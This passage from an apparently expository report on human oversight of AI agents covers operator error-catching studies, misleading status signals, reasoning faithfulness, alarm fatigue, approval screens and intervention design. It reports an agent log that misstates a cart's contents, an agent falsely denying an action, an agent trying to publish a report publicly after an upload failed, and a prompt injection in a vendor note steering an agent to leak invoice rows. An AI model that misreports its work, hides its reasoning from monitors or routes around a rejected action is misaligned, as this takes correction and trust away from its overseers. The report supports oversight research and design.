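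A recent failure may also make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the failure and the defect. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. If the effect is real, showing operators an example of a failure at the start of a shift would do little to keep them careful for the rest of it.

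### More results than anyone can check

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked 12 psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that had graded students' tests. Each had 20 minutes to review 82 gradings, or less than 15 seconds per grading. Most began by regrading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, but they soon found this unworkable, and many found it frustrating. One participant said the layout of the answers had brought back old grading habits.

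In the workshops that followed, participants designed displays to discourage people from regrading every test. All four groups sorted or grouped the tests to focus on some of them, such as those with full marks or no marks. One group wanted to check students who had narrowly failed. Two groups left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting each grade because such buttons imply that the overseer should decide every case. Participants also asked for confidence scores and the reasons for each grade.

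These are preferences, and Faas and colleagues did not measure whether the designs helped people find errors. The experiments on advice give little reason to expect confidence scores to help much. Some of the other preferences could make oversight worse. All four groups discussed wanting to finish quickly and have fun, and participants in two of them tried to do this by concentrating on the tests that were easiest to check. If a company lets operators choose which cases to check, they may also favor the easy ones. One participant felt bad about taking points away from students, which could discourage an overseer from looking for grades that are too high.

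Choosing which answers to check matters because checking them all takes a long time. In Grunde-McLaughlin's third study, people took an average of 221 seconds per answer with the new interface and caught 13 of 24 errors. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. At the study's speed and catch rate, checking them all would take 61 hours, catch about 27 errors and miss about 23. That is 2.3 hours of work per error caught, which is worthwhile if catching an error is worth more than 2.3 hours of an operator's time. The estimate also depends on people staying as alert when one answer in 20 is wrong as they were when half were wrong, which is unlikely.

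### What may change with stronger models

The agents in these experiments were weaker than the best available at the end of 2026, some of them much weaker.

| Study | What people could do | Model or agent |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Edit plans; approve or change actions live | GPT-3.5-turbo |
| Tang and colleagues | Pause or skip a recorded run | OpenAI's Operator |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, second study | Review finished runs | GPT-4o |
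| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Review finished runs | GPT-5 |
| Faas and colleagues | Review finished gradings | o4-mini |
| Zhao and colleagues | Look up facts in finished traces | Qwen3.5-27B |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Test and correct code before handing it over | Coding agent with planted defects |

These agents' failure rates will not carry over to newer models. A stronger model would probably split the currency trades into two steps and scroll down to the missing recipes. The gains from live approval may also shrink, because people in He and colleagues' experiment were partly correcting blunders that newer agents seldom make. The harm from people editing good plans would remain.

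People's difficulty recognizing errors is more likely to persist, and it could get worse. The remaining errors would be less obvious and occur in runs that otherwise look reasonable. In the calculation above, if wrong runs looked reasonable as often as right ones, reading the process would not help the operator distinguish them. Operators who rarely see an error would also have less reason to look for one. Dissanayake and colleagues' results do not depend on a model's strength in the same way, because the researchers planted the defects, but a stronger agent might make defects that are harder to find than theirs.

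Stronger models could also improve the displays. Grunde-McLaughlin's studies used requirements, assumptions and highlights written by hand, but a company would need a model to produce them for every run. A second model could check each requirement against the sources instead of repeating the agent's account. Nobody has yet shown that operators catch more errors with such a display.

Some of the disagreements in the first study came from people's preferences rather than the model's ability. Ticket prices at the aquarium varied by day, and the three people who noticed wanted different calculations, using the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices. No agent could have known which calculation a person wanted without asking, so even with a better model, the display would have to show which one the agent had used.

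## Signals that misreport the agent's state

A display can put the right facts in the right place and still mislead an operator if one of its signals is false. For example, "refund paid" may mean that the agent sent a request to pay (the commanded state), that the agent wrote that the payment went through (the reported state), or that the payment service's own records show the money leaving the account (the measured state). These states usually agree, so a designer can show whichever is easiest to obtain, and nobody will notice until they differ.

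### The light at Three Mile Island

Early on March 28, 1979, pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the cooling system rose, a relief valve opened to release it, and the reactor shut itself down. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open and let cooling water escape for 2 hours and 22 minutes. More than a third of the system's capacity drained away in the first 100 minutes, and eventually the top of the reactor core had no water around it and overheated.

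A light on the control panel correctly indicated that the electric power used to open the valve had gone off. The operators assumed that the valve had shut, but nothing on the panel sensed its position. A short account by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the instruments as indicating that the valve was closed, which was the operators' interpretation of the light.

The operators did have indirect evidence. Escaping steam and water heated the drain pipe below the valve, and one emergency procedure listed 200 °F as a sign that the valve was open. But the operators were used to high readings, which they attributed to a slight leak from this valve or another, and the shift supervisor remembered readings just over 200 °F before the accident. When the pipe reached 285 °F during the accident, he attributed it to heat left over from the valve's normal opening. Because ordinary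 readings had already reached the warning level, the crew had learned to discount a good independent check on the light.

A working instrument can also mislead operators if its reading doesn't track what they need to know. One instrument correctly showed that the water level in the pressurizer, the tank below the relief valve, was high and rising. The operators concluded that the system had plenty of water and cut back the emergency pumps. In fact, steam forming in the reactor was pushing water up into the tank. The operators needed to know how much water covered the core, and the NRC notes that no instrument showed this.

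The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island recommended considering instruments that show "the actual position of valves." Within a year of the accident, *Acoustic Monitoring of Relief Valve Position* (1980), from the US electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, examined whether sound could reveal a valve's position, since flow through an open valve makes noise regardless of the command the valve has received.

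### Three items in the log, two in the cart

One participant in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* had the web agent add garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The log recorded that the agent had added three items. The participant believed the log, but the cart in the browser held only two.

| | Relief valve | Shopping cart | Duplicate refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commanded | Power to open the valve is off | Put three items in the cart | Pay $80 on this order |
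| Reported | No separate report | "Three items added" | "Successful" |
| Measured | No direct sensor; a hot drain pipe | Two items in the cart | Two payments of $80 |

The agent's log is in one way more misleading than the light. Someone who knew the wiring could have worked out that the light showed only the power supply. The log was worded as if someone had looked in the cart, so the participant could not tell from the wording whether anything had checked it.

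The interface also had a live view of the browser, where the operator could have found the correct number. A better display would read the number of items from the cart page and show it beside the number requested, as in "Requested 3, in cart 2". The operator could then notice the mismatch quickly, without first having to suspect that the log was wrong.

### Ecological displays with bad data

Vicente and Rasmussen worried from the start that operators might keep trusting an ecological display when its data were wrong. Such a display shows how readings are related, which should make an inconsistent reading stand out. But operators can also easily mistake a clear picture of the plant for its actual state.

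Reising and Sanderson tested this on a simulated pasteurizing plant, in an experiment that Borst and colleagues summarize. People diagnosed faults with either an ecological display or a conventional diagram, and the plant had either ample instruments or the bare minimum. The ecological display with ample instruments gave the best diagnoses. With minimal instruments, performance with the ecological display fell much further than with the diagram and ended up slightly worse, although this final difference was not statistically significant.

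Suppose the heated tank has no outlet meter, so the designer calculates the outflow by subtracting the change in volume from the inflow. With the leak, 6 liters a minute come in and the volume stays the same, so the display shows 6 liters a minute going out. The balance would be zero and the graphic would look normal during any leak, because the designer has used the balance to produce the missing number and can't also use it to find a fault. The designer of a refund display would make the same mistake by filling gaps in the warehouse records with the agent's notes about what customers had returned.

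St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013), in *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, found a more encouraging result with DURESS III, a later version of the two-reservoir simulation. They gradually added noise to some of the sensors. At every noise level, people with the ecological display reached their targets faster than people with the other display, with fewer and shorter oscillations.

The two results are compatible, since noise is a milder problem than a missing instrument. A noisy gauge fluctuates around the true value, so a person can see that it is unreliable and roughly average it by eye. The noise experiment also measured how well people controlled the plant, while the pasteurizer experiment measured diagnosis. But an agent's false report, such as "Three items added", is plausible and does not fluctuate, so rereading it does not reveal the error.

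The air traffic experiment by Borst and colleagues comes closer to this problem, because the advice relied on the aircraft's self-reported positions, while radar measured the same positions independently. In the fault scenarios, one aircraft's broadcast put it 7.5 nautical miles behind its radar position, which made three of the four pieces of advice wrong. The participants knew that such errors could occur and could see both sources on the screen. They still often accepted wrong advice, and only three of the 16 rejected all or nearly all of it.

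That count makes them look worse than they were, since some accepted advice only to gain manual control of the aircraft. Even so, showing a measurement on the screen clearly does not guarantee that people will compare it with the report, or that they can. Borst and colleagues calculated that an error of this size is too small to see in the diagram when the aircraft are more than 50 nautical miles apart. Software can subtract one position from another at any distance, so it should do the comparison and let the operator decide what to do about the difference.

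False signals can also damage trust in correct ones. Bijsterbosch's thesis on the same experiment, *Sensor Failures in Air Traffic Control Decision-Making* (2015), reports that some participants became hesitant to accept any advice, even when it was based on correct data. This happened particularly to those whose first scenarios included a sensor failure.

### Licensed operators and falsified indicators

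An attacker can falsify a display. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility in 2010, made the control room's displays show normal operation so that nobody would intervene. *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Adams, Murchison and Bruneau, 2019) describes a pilot experiment on what licensed operators do when their indicators are false.

Two operators worked as a crew in a full-scale simulator at Idaho National Laboratory. They faced two kinds of coolant loss, one a stuck-open relief valve modeled on the Three Mile Island accident. Each kind occurred once with accurate indicators and twice with indicators that falsely showed normal conditions. The researchers expected the false indicators to make the plant less safe and the operators' work harder.

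The core had enough cooling in every scenario, and the operators' ratings of their workload and performance did not differ significantly between true and false indicators. The operators noticed that some readings didn't fit the actions they had taken, and joked during one review that it could be a cyberattack. But they told the researchers that their job was to follow the procedures and keep the plant safe, and that an incident response team normally makes the diagnosis once the plant is stable.

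The experiment involved only one crew of two, so it can't show that false indicators are harmless. The scenarios with true indicators came first, while the operators were still struggling to find the right panels, which probably made those scenarios seem harder. The operators also switched partway through from diagnosing the fault to following procedures. The plant's automatic safety systems handled part of the response, which limits the experiment but is useful for designers, since a protection that doesn't rely on the display still works when the display is wrong. An equivalent for the refund agent would be a payment service that blocks refunds totalling more than the price of an order, provided that it keeps its own record of earlier payments.

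### The agent's reasoning as an instrument

An agent's written reasoning would be a good guide to why it acted if the text reliably changed whenever the considerations behind the action changed. Researchers can test this by adding a consideration and seeing whether it appears in the text.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored one answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

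A model can follow a hint like that without working anything out. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) found that written reasoning is much more revealing when the task is too hard for the model to do without it. The model then does part of its computation in the text and cannot easily leave that part out.

This suggests that reasoning text gives operators a better record of long plans than of small choices. An agent that has to move a database in 12 steps will probably write the steps down, but an agent may pick the first of several similar products, or fill in a missing price, without mentioning it. People who oversee agents already tend to miss errors in these small choices.

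Both papers tested older models, so their percentages will not apply to newer ones. A company can repeat the test on its own agent, for instance by noting on some refund claims that the customer is an important client, when that is irrelevant to the claim. If the note changes the agent's decisions but seldom appears in its reasoning, the operator should not rely on the reasoning to reveal favoritism.

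Reasoning text can still be valuable when it reveals a problem. Suppose an agent guesses a missing price in 10% of its runs, and its reasoning mentions the guess in a quarter of those. If the operator reads "I will estimate the youth price," there has been a guess. If the reasoning does not mention one, the chance that the agent guessed anyway is

0.10 × 0.75 / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 7.7%.

Finding no admissions in the reasoning lowers the risk only from 10% to 7.7%. It therefore makes sense to have software search for admissions, but their absence is not a good reason for an operator to feel reassured.

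Even reasoning that faithfully reflects what drove the agent can be wrong about the world. The shopping agent may have based its later steps on the mistaken assumption that the cart held three items. Other false reports are harder to explain as simple mistakes. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had falsely denied something it had done. A developer needs to know which kind of failure occurred, because a misread web page and a false denial need very different fixes. In either case, the operator can check the cart to see what it holds.

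### Stated confidence

An agent's stated confidence, such as "I am 98% sure this invoice is correct," is another signal, and a company can calibrate it. If staff check 100 invoices marked 98% and find that 90 were correct, the display should show 90% instead. Staff would have to repeat the check after each model update, since the same stated confidence may correspond to a different accuracy in the new version.

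Calibration is hard to verify where small differences in confidence change the decision. In the first section's example, holding a $300 invoice is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above about 1.7%, so a stated confidence of 98% means hold and 99% means pay. To measure an error rate of about 1.5% to within half a percentage point, staff would have to check roughly 2,300 invoices. A small company may never have that many checked cases, so it should treat the agent's 98% and 99% as equivalent.

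Confidence also applies only to the question the agent assessed. The refund agent could have been 99% confident, and correct, that each customer was owed $80, even though its payment tool paid 30 of them twice.

### Measuring effects and labeling the rest

All this points to a rule for operators' displays: measure the agent's effects in the work domain by some route that does not pass through the agent, and mark whatever comes only from the agent as its own report. For one refund, the display might look like this:

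| What the operator sees | Where it comes from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| $80 left the shop's account at 2:02 pm | Payment service's record | Measured |
| Confirmation email sent | Agent's log | Agent's report, unchecked |
| Second payment of $80 requested | Agent's tool call | Requested, result unknown |
| Returned lamp | Warehouse feed silent since 1:30 pm | No current reading |

"Customer refunded" would claim too much in the first line, because the shop can measure money leaving its own account but not money arriving in the customer's. The light at Three Mile Island would likewise have been less dangerous if it had been labeled "power to valve off." The last line matters because a display that keeps showing an old value after a feed fails gives a false reading instead of indicating that the reading is missing.

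Designers have to check that a measurement is independent of the agent. If the agent's browser is showing an outdated copy of the cart, asking the agent to look again will produce the same error. Screenshots are better evidence than the agent's description of them, but the system in the web-agent study sometimes captured a page before it had loaded. Several participants in that study also worried about answers the agent had taken from AI-generated summaries on search pages, which, like the agent's own text, are not measurements. An independent sensor can still break, as the one on the 737 MAX did, so a payment or action that could do serious harm needs more than one independent measurement.

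Nobody seems to have tested whether such labels make operators catch more errors. If nine lines out of ten carry the words "agent's report, unchecked," operators will probably stop noticing them. The labels should therefore be most useful before the display is finished, when the designer can use them to find important lines that still lack a measurement.

### Where measurement is costly or impossible

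The nuclear industry has argued for decades about the cost of independent measurement. In 2004, the BWR Owners' Group, which represents owners of boiling water reactors, objected to the separate systems that show the position of relief valves after an accident. It said that the systems were expensive for several owners and had no identified safety benefit, and pointed out that the plants already had temperature sensors on the discharge pipes. The argument is reasonable in principle, because a second measurement adds little if a good one already exists. The owners did have an obvious interest in saving the money, and their reactors are of a different type from the one at Three Mile Island.

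Similarly, one plant's operating limits, in a document from the NRC, allow the reactor to keep running if the pressure switches that show a relief valve's position fail, as long as operators can determine the position from other readings, including the temperature of the discharge pipe. An agent's operator can often use indirect evidence too. The shop cannot see whether a customer has read an email, but its mail server records whether the customer's server accepted it. As with the leaking valve, if the mail server reports failures all day for harmless reasons, staff will ignore the failure that matters, so somebody has to keep harmless failures out of the normal reading.

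Sampling is another way to save money. NRC (1986) guidance cites a requirement that someone observe valves with remote indicators at least once every two years to verify that the indicators are accurate. A company could similarly check a sample of its agent's reports. If staff check 60 randomly chosen reports of "email sent" and all are true, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% are false, because a 5% rate would produce a sample with no false reports less than 5% of the time. The company would need to check far more often than every two years, because an agent can change overnight with a new model or a redesigned website, whereas valves mostly wear out gradually. Sampling could also miss a single $50,000 payment, which is worth checking directly even at considerable cost.

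Operators can't check some of an agent's claims against its logs. An agent researching the heat pump market may write that it found no evidence of falling sales. Software can record the agent's searches and the pages it opened, but not whether it overlooked a sentence on one of them. A person could repeat the research, but that would take about as much work as doing it without the agent. Having a second AI model reread the pages would take less work, but if both models tend to misread the same kind of table, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

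The second half of the rule still applies in such cases, and it should affect what the system allows as well as the label. If only the agent's word supports a step, the system should not let that step trigger anything irreversible. A draft can rely on an unchecked claim that sales are steady, since the manufacturer can still question it. But someone should check the sales figures before the manufacturer signs a contract for a factory.

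## When to call the operator and what to show

Even an accurate signal uses some of the operator's attention. An alarm indicates that something may be wrong. An approval request holds an action until the operator approves it, and a checkpoint pauses the agent at a set stage so the operator can review its work. All three interrupt the operator, and the same calculation can help decide when to use them, although designers often treat them as separate features.

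### When an interruption pays

The first section's rule was to check a payment when the chance of an error times the possible loss, *p* × *L*, exceeds the cost of checking, *c*. That rule assumes that the check always catches the mistake. In practice an operator may approve a wrong payment anyway or respond too late, so an interruption pays only when

*p* × *e* × *L* > *c*,

where *e* is the chance that the operator prevents the harm and *c* is now the cost of the interruption.

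Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a measured value of *e*. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused it. A catch rate that low would raise the threshold for interrupting from 1.7% to about 12% for the $300 invoice that costs $5 to check.

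Testers who have none of their own files at stake may be less careful than real users, and Anthropic was arguing for an automated check that it wanted customers to adopt. It is still worrying that testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Tiredness may explain part of the drop. If the requests themselves caused much of it, each needless interruption also makes the operator less likely to catch the next problem, so a designer who counts only staff time in *c* will interrupt too often.

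The cost of a call should also include the cost of good actions that the operator stops by mistake. If operators reject 10% of correct payments and each rejection costs $20 to fix, that adds about $2 to the average call.

### Twenty-four alarms an hour

Software has to estimate *p* before deciding whether to call anyone. Suppose an agent takes 400 actions an hour, 1% of them harmful, and a detector flags 95% of the harmful actions and 5% of the harmless ones.

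| | Actions an hour | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4 | 3.8 |
| Harmless | 396 | 19.8 |
| Total | 400 | 23.6 |

The operator gets about 24 alarms an hour, and only about four are real. The detector is fairly accurate, but harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

If a call costs $5 and the possible loss is $300, each of these calls is worth making when the operator is as alert as the average tester in Anthropic's study, whose catch rate was 13.6%. The expected benefit is then 0.16 × 0.136 × $300, or about $6.50. At the 5% catch rate seen late in a session, the expected benefit falls to about $2.40, less than the cost of the call.

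Process plants have standards for how many alarms an operator can handle. The best-known guide is EEMUA 191, which the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association published in a fourth edition as *Alarm Systems* (2024). The American standard ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682 contain similar figures. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), which draws on the third edition of the guide, gives these targets for one operator's console:

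| Alarms in ten minutes | Rating |
|---|---|
| About 1 on average | On target |
| About 2 on average | Sub-optimal |
| More than 2 on average | Poor |
| More than 10 in any one period | Alarm flood |

The detector in the example averages about four alarms every ten minutes, which would be poor by this standard. Chemical Engineering magazine reports that published guides put the most an operator can manage in the long run at 12 alarms an hour, though it says more research is needed to validate these targets.

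Many plants have far more alarms than recommended. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares the recommended 144 alarms a day with actual averages of 1,200 in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes an account in which Esso's investigators counted 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift, or about 12 a minute.

The plant figures may not suit AI agents, because they depend on how long an operator takes to respond. The IChemE guidance assumes that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess the situation, correct it and see the process recover. Approving or rejecting one action may take half a minute, so 24 requests an hour would take only about 12 minutes. But people in the trace-reading experiments needed 221 seconds to check a finished run, and 24 such checks would take 88 minutes. A company should therefore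 measure its own operators' response times, and use the plant targets only until it has them.

Another principle carries over more easily. HSE, the UK's safety regulator, says in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out. The line about unusually long reasoning in the first section's example would not qualify as an alarm, because it calls for no particular response.

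### Whether fewer alarms prevent more harm

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for a real detector. Its first stage is a quick filter that flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of harmful ones. A second stage re-examines whatever the filter flagged. Together they flag only 0.4% of harmless actions but miss 17% of harmful ones. Here is how they would perform on the 400 actions:

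| | Example detector | Anthropic's first stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms an hour | 23.6 | 37.4 | 4.9 |
| Share that are real | 16% | 10% | 68% |
| Harmful actions missed an hour | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The two-stage detector could prevent more harm than the example detector, even though it misses more than three times as many harmful actions. With the example detector, an operator gets 24 alarms an hour and has seen 50 after about two hours. If they then catch 5% of the harmful actions flagged, they prevent about 0.2 an hour. With the two-stage detector, an operator gets five alarms an hour, takes ten hours to reach 50, and would prevent about 0.6 harmful actions an hour at the early catch rate of 17%.

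This comparison is rough because it assumes that alarms wear people down as permission requests seemed to. The miss rate is also uncertain, since it comes from 52 real cases, which are consistent with a rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Fewer requests may not make people more careful, either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

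| How people gave permission | Requests seen | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18 | 60% |
| Approved only actions that an AI model had flagged | 10 | 54% |
| Set standing rules in advance | 10.9 on average | 40% |

The model flagged all seven unrequested actions, so 70% of the requests in the second group deserved attention, compared with 39% in the first. The second group still blocked no more of the unrequested actions than the first. In the third group, people could set each kind of action to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an unrequested action, they approved it two-thirds of the time.

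An 11-minute session is too short to test fatigue. Some approvals were also reasonable, since nearly everyone was happy for the assistant to phone the airport and confirm the flight. But the result is a reason not to assume that an operator who gets fewer alarms will make good use of each one.

Software can sometimes avoid calling the operator. When Anthropic's detector blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent, which looks for a safer way to proceed. The system calls a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm then usually leads to one retry, without involving the operator. A refund agent could similarly queue a suspicious payment for review in the afternoon, as long as the customer can wait.

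### How people handle an agent's requests

Claude Code's users approved 93% of permission requests according to Anthropic's account of how it built the detector, and 97% according to its August 2026 article. These figures are weaker evidence of carelessness than they appear, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 1% were harmful. Users' responses to the planted commands are better evidence, because all of those commands should have been refused.

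Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People usually know what they wanted and can say if a plan does something else, but they may not understand a long command. Operators may therefore be more useful for questions about the user's intentions. The detector's mistakes also support this. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to, for instance by treating "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. However, people may reject a plan just to improve it, and in the experiments described earlier they often trusted flawed plans.

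People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. That share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over the same range of experience, interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

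Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, but users who approve each step have less reason to interrupt, and experienced users may attempt harder tasks. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Few of these interruptions may have prevented any harm.

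Practitioners' own accounts are similar. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, about half of the 107 people who answered questions on permissions said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. Three quarters said they check requests to write, delete or gain wider privileges more closely. A third admitted they had become less careful over time, and the true share may be higher.

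Anthropic argues that regulators should not require approval for every action. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that position, but the evidence on fatigue supports it. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would take far less of the operator's attention. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions taken by its customers' agents appear irreversible, which would be about three requests an hour in the example. An agent whose main job is to send emails would produce many more requests.

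Checkpoints involve a different trade-off, between the operator's time and wasted work. According to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), most current systems ask the user to check only the final result, but the study's 48 participants preferred to confirm at intermediate points. Suppose an agent runs for 40 one-minute steps, and each step has a 2% chance of an error that spoils everything after it. With one check at the end, the agent wastes about 13 minutes on average. Checking every ten steps cuts this to about four minutes, if the operator catches every error and the agent restarts from the last good step.

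The three extra checks save the agent about nine minutes. That may justify a glance at a short summary, but rarely three careful reviews, unless there is a deadline. Irreversible steps still need a check beforehand.

### What the operator needs on the screen

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request was uninformative. For example, approving the routine-looking command `python3 setup.py` authorizes whatever code the script contains.

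Even an exact description of the next action may not tell the operator enough. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only," but because of instructions hidden in a vendor's note, the agent fills a file called report.csv with the individual invoice rows. It then requests approval to email the auditor that file. The recipient is correct and the file name is harmless, so the operator can recognize the problem only by knowing where the file's contents came from.

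Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the approval screen on 80 volunteers, 20 per version. The volunteers judged equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instruction and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
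| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Better information raised *e* in the interruption rule from 45% to 76%. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The further gain from stating their combined effect could be due to chance, and it disappeared when the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps. These volunteers also saw a harmful request half the time, so they had more reason to be suspicious than most operators do.

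The statement of the combined effect came from software that tracked which files the agent had used to make others. The software did not rely on the agent's account, so it avoided the problem of self-reported signals. But it detected only 89% of the violations in a separate test, and an operator who relies on the statement may overlook violations that the software misses.

The table below extends the example with invented details to show what an operator needs when deciding whether to intervene.

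| Information | On the screen |
|---|---|
| What is about to change | The auditor will receive report.csv, which contains raw invoice rows. You asked for "summary totals only." |
| Whether anyone can undo it | No, not after the email goes out. |
| Time left | The auditor needs the totals by 5 pm. If you do not answer, the agent will not send the file. |
| Available actions and their effects | Send totals only; reject this email; forbid any transfer of the raw rows; stop the run and keep the files. |
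| Who is in control | The agent has paused. Only you can release the email. |

The line on time should include what happens if nobody answers. Waiting is usually the safer default for an irreversible action, but it can do harm, for instance if a payment is due at midnight.

The operator needs separate options for rejecting one action and ruling out a whole approach, as *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Likewise, if an operator rejects only the email to the auditor, the agent might put the raw rows in a shared folder.

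### Stopping, undoing and taking over

To intervene, operators need more than an emergency stop. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes interventions as temporary changes, after which the automation resumes. The main example is a self-parking car. The driver might pause it while preschoolers pass, take over the steering to avoid the ground around a tree, or have the car turn further from the tree this time.

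An operator of a refund agent could do much the same by pausing payments during an outage, paying one difficult claim by hand, or lowering the maximum refund to $50 for the afternoon. These interventions take different amounts of effort, and the screen should make it easy to find the smallest one that is adequate. Herrmann wants such an interface to suggest possible steps and let people start, end and revise an intervention quickly.

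Stopping an agent in the middle of a task is complicated. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, a 2025 review of 22 agent systems, points out that the system may abort an action at once or finish the current step, and that it needs a safe way to roll back or follow up after a takeover. The button should show the operator what will happen, with a label such as "Stop after this payment" or "Stop now; one payment may be incomplete" instead of just "Stop".

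After a takeover, the operator also has to know what the agent is still doing. Otherwise, the operator and the agent might both email the totals to the auditor, or each might leave it to the other. Herrmann requires that users can clearly see whether the automation has resumed, so that they cannot forget to hand back control or wrongly assume that they have. For example, the display should show when the $50 limit will expire and who set it. When the agent resumes, it should reread the orders, because the operator may have changed them.

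### Whether fewer calls leave operators unprepared

An operator who approves every action at least sees what the agent is doing, but one who is called only a few times a day may be out of practice and know little about the current run, which is one of the ironies of automation. Applying the interruption rule to each call separately leaves this out, because a call that prevents no harm today could help the operator respond better next month.

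Little evidence supports using routine approvals as practice. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more requests, and many practitioners reported becoming less careful. Someone who approves hundreds of harmless commands mostly practices approving, and seldom learns whether a decision was wrong.

Anthropic's experienced users seem to stay ready to intervene without frequent approvals, but this may not apply to an employee who supervises refunds for strangers. Those users gave the agent its task themselves and often knew the code, and the employee has neither advantage.

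The loss of context is a more serious problem because it both lowers *e* and raises *c*. Gaube and colleagues note that people need enough situation awareness to take over from an AI system safely. If an operator needs four minutes to understand a case and the payment goes out in two, the call comes too late to stop the payment. The software should hold the payment before calling the operator, and include a few lines on what the agent has done since the last review.

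Operators can practice outside these calls. Herrmann describes a plant operator who gets a warning that a pump will fail, keeps a spare ready, and leaves the old pump running to see whether the prediction is right. Without risking any money, the operator of a refund agent could replay old cases or test how many past errors a lower payment limit would have caught.

A company could also plant one harmful-looking request a day in each operator's queue, block its effects and tell the operator afterwards whether they caught it. With 20 operators, this would produce 100 results in a working week, enough to estimate *e* to within about ten percentage points. It would add little to the 40 or so alarms that the two-stage detector produces in an eight-hour shift. No one has tested whether this would keep operators skilled, and they might learn to recognize the planted requests.

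Such practice suits decisions that can wait a few minutes. If a job requires someone to take over within seconds, an operator who is rarely called will probably be too slow, so the agent needs to be able to stop the work safely by itself.

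## Overlapping roles and the information that passes between them

A programmer who uses a coding agent is often both operator and developer. They check the agent's work and stop it when it goes wrong, as an operator does, and they write its instructions, as a developer does. Other people can do only part of one job. An office worker may be able to stop an agent but not know whether its output is right, and a firm may run an agent on a model it cannot inspect or change. All of them can still consider separately whether to step in now and what to change for next time, but they may need information from someone else to decide either one.

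### Programmers who supervise coding agents

Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed 17 programmers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee coding agents, and published the results in June 2026. Twelve of the programmers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all but one of the 17 used agents at least several times a week. The researchers identified four forms of oversight, which differ in how long their effects last.

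| Oversight work | What the programmers did | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits in advance | Wrote standing instructions; listed things the agent must never delete | Every later run |
| Planning with the agent | Agreed on a plan; split the task into small parts; sometimes wrote the hardest piece of code themselves | This task |
| Monitoring during the run | Glanced at the log; looked for signs of trouble such as an unusually long run | This run |
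| Reviewing afterwards | Read the changed code; ran tests; asked for corrections | This result |

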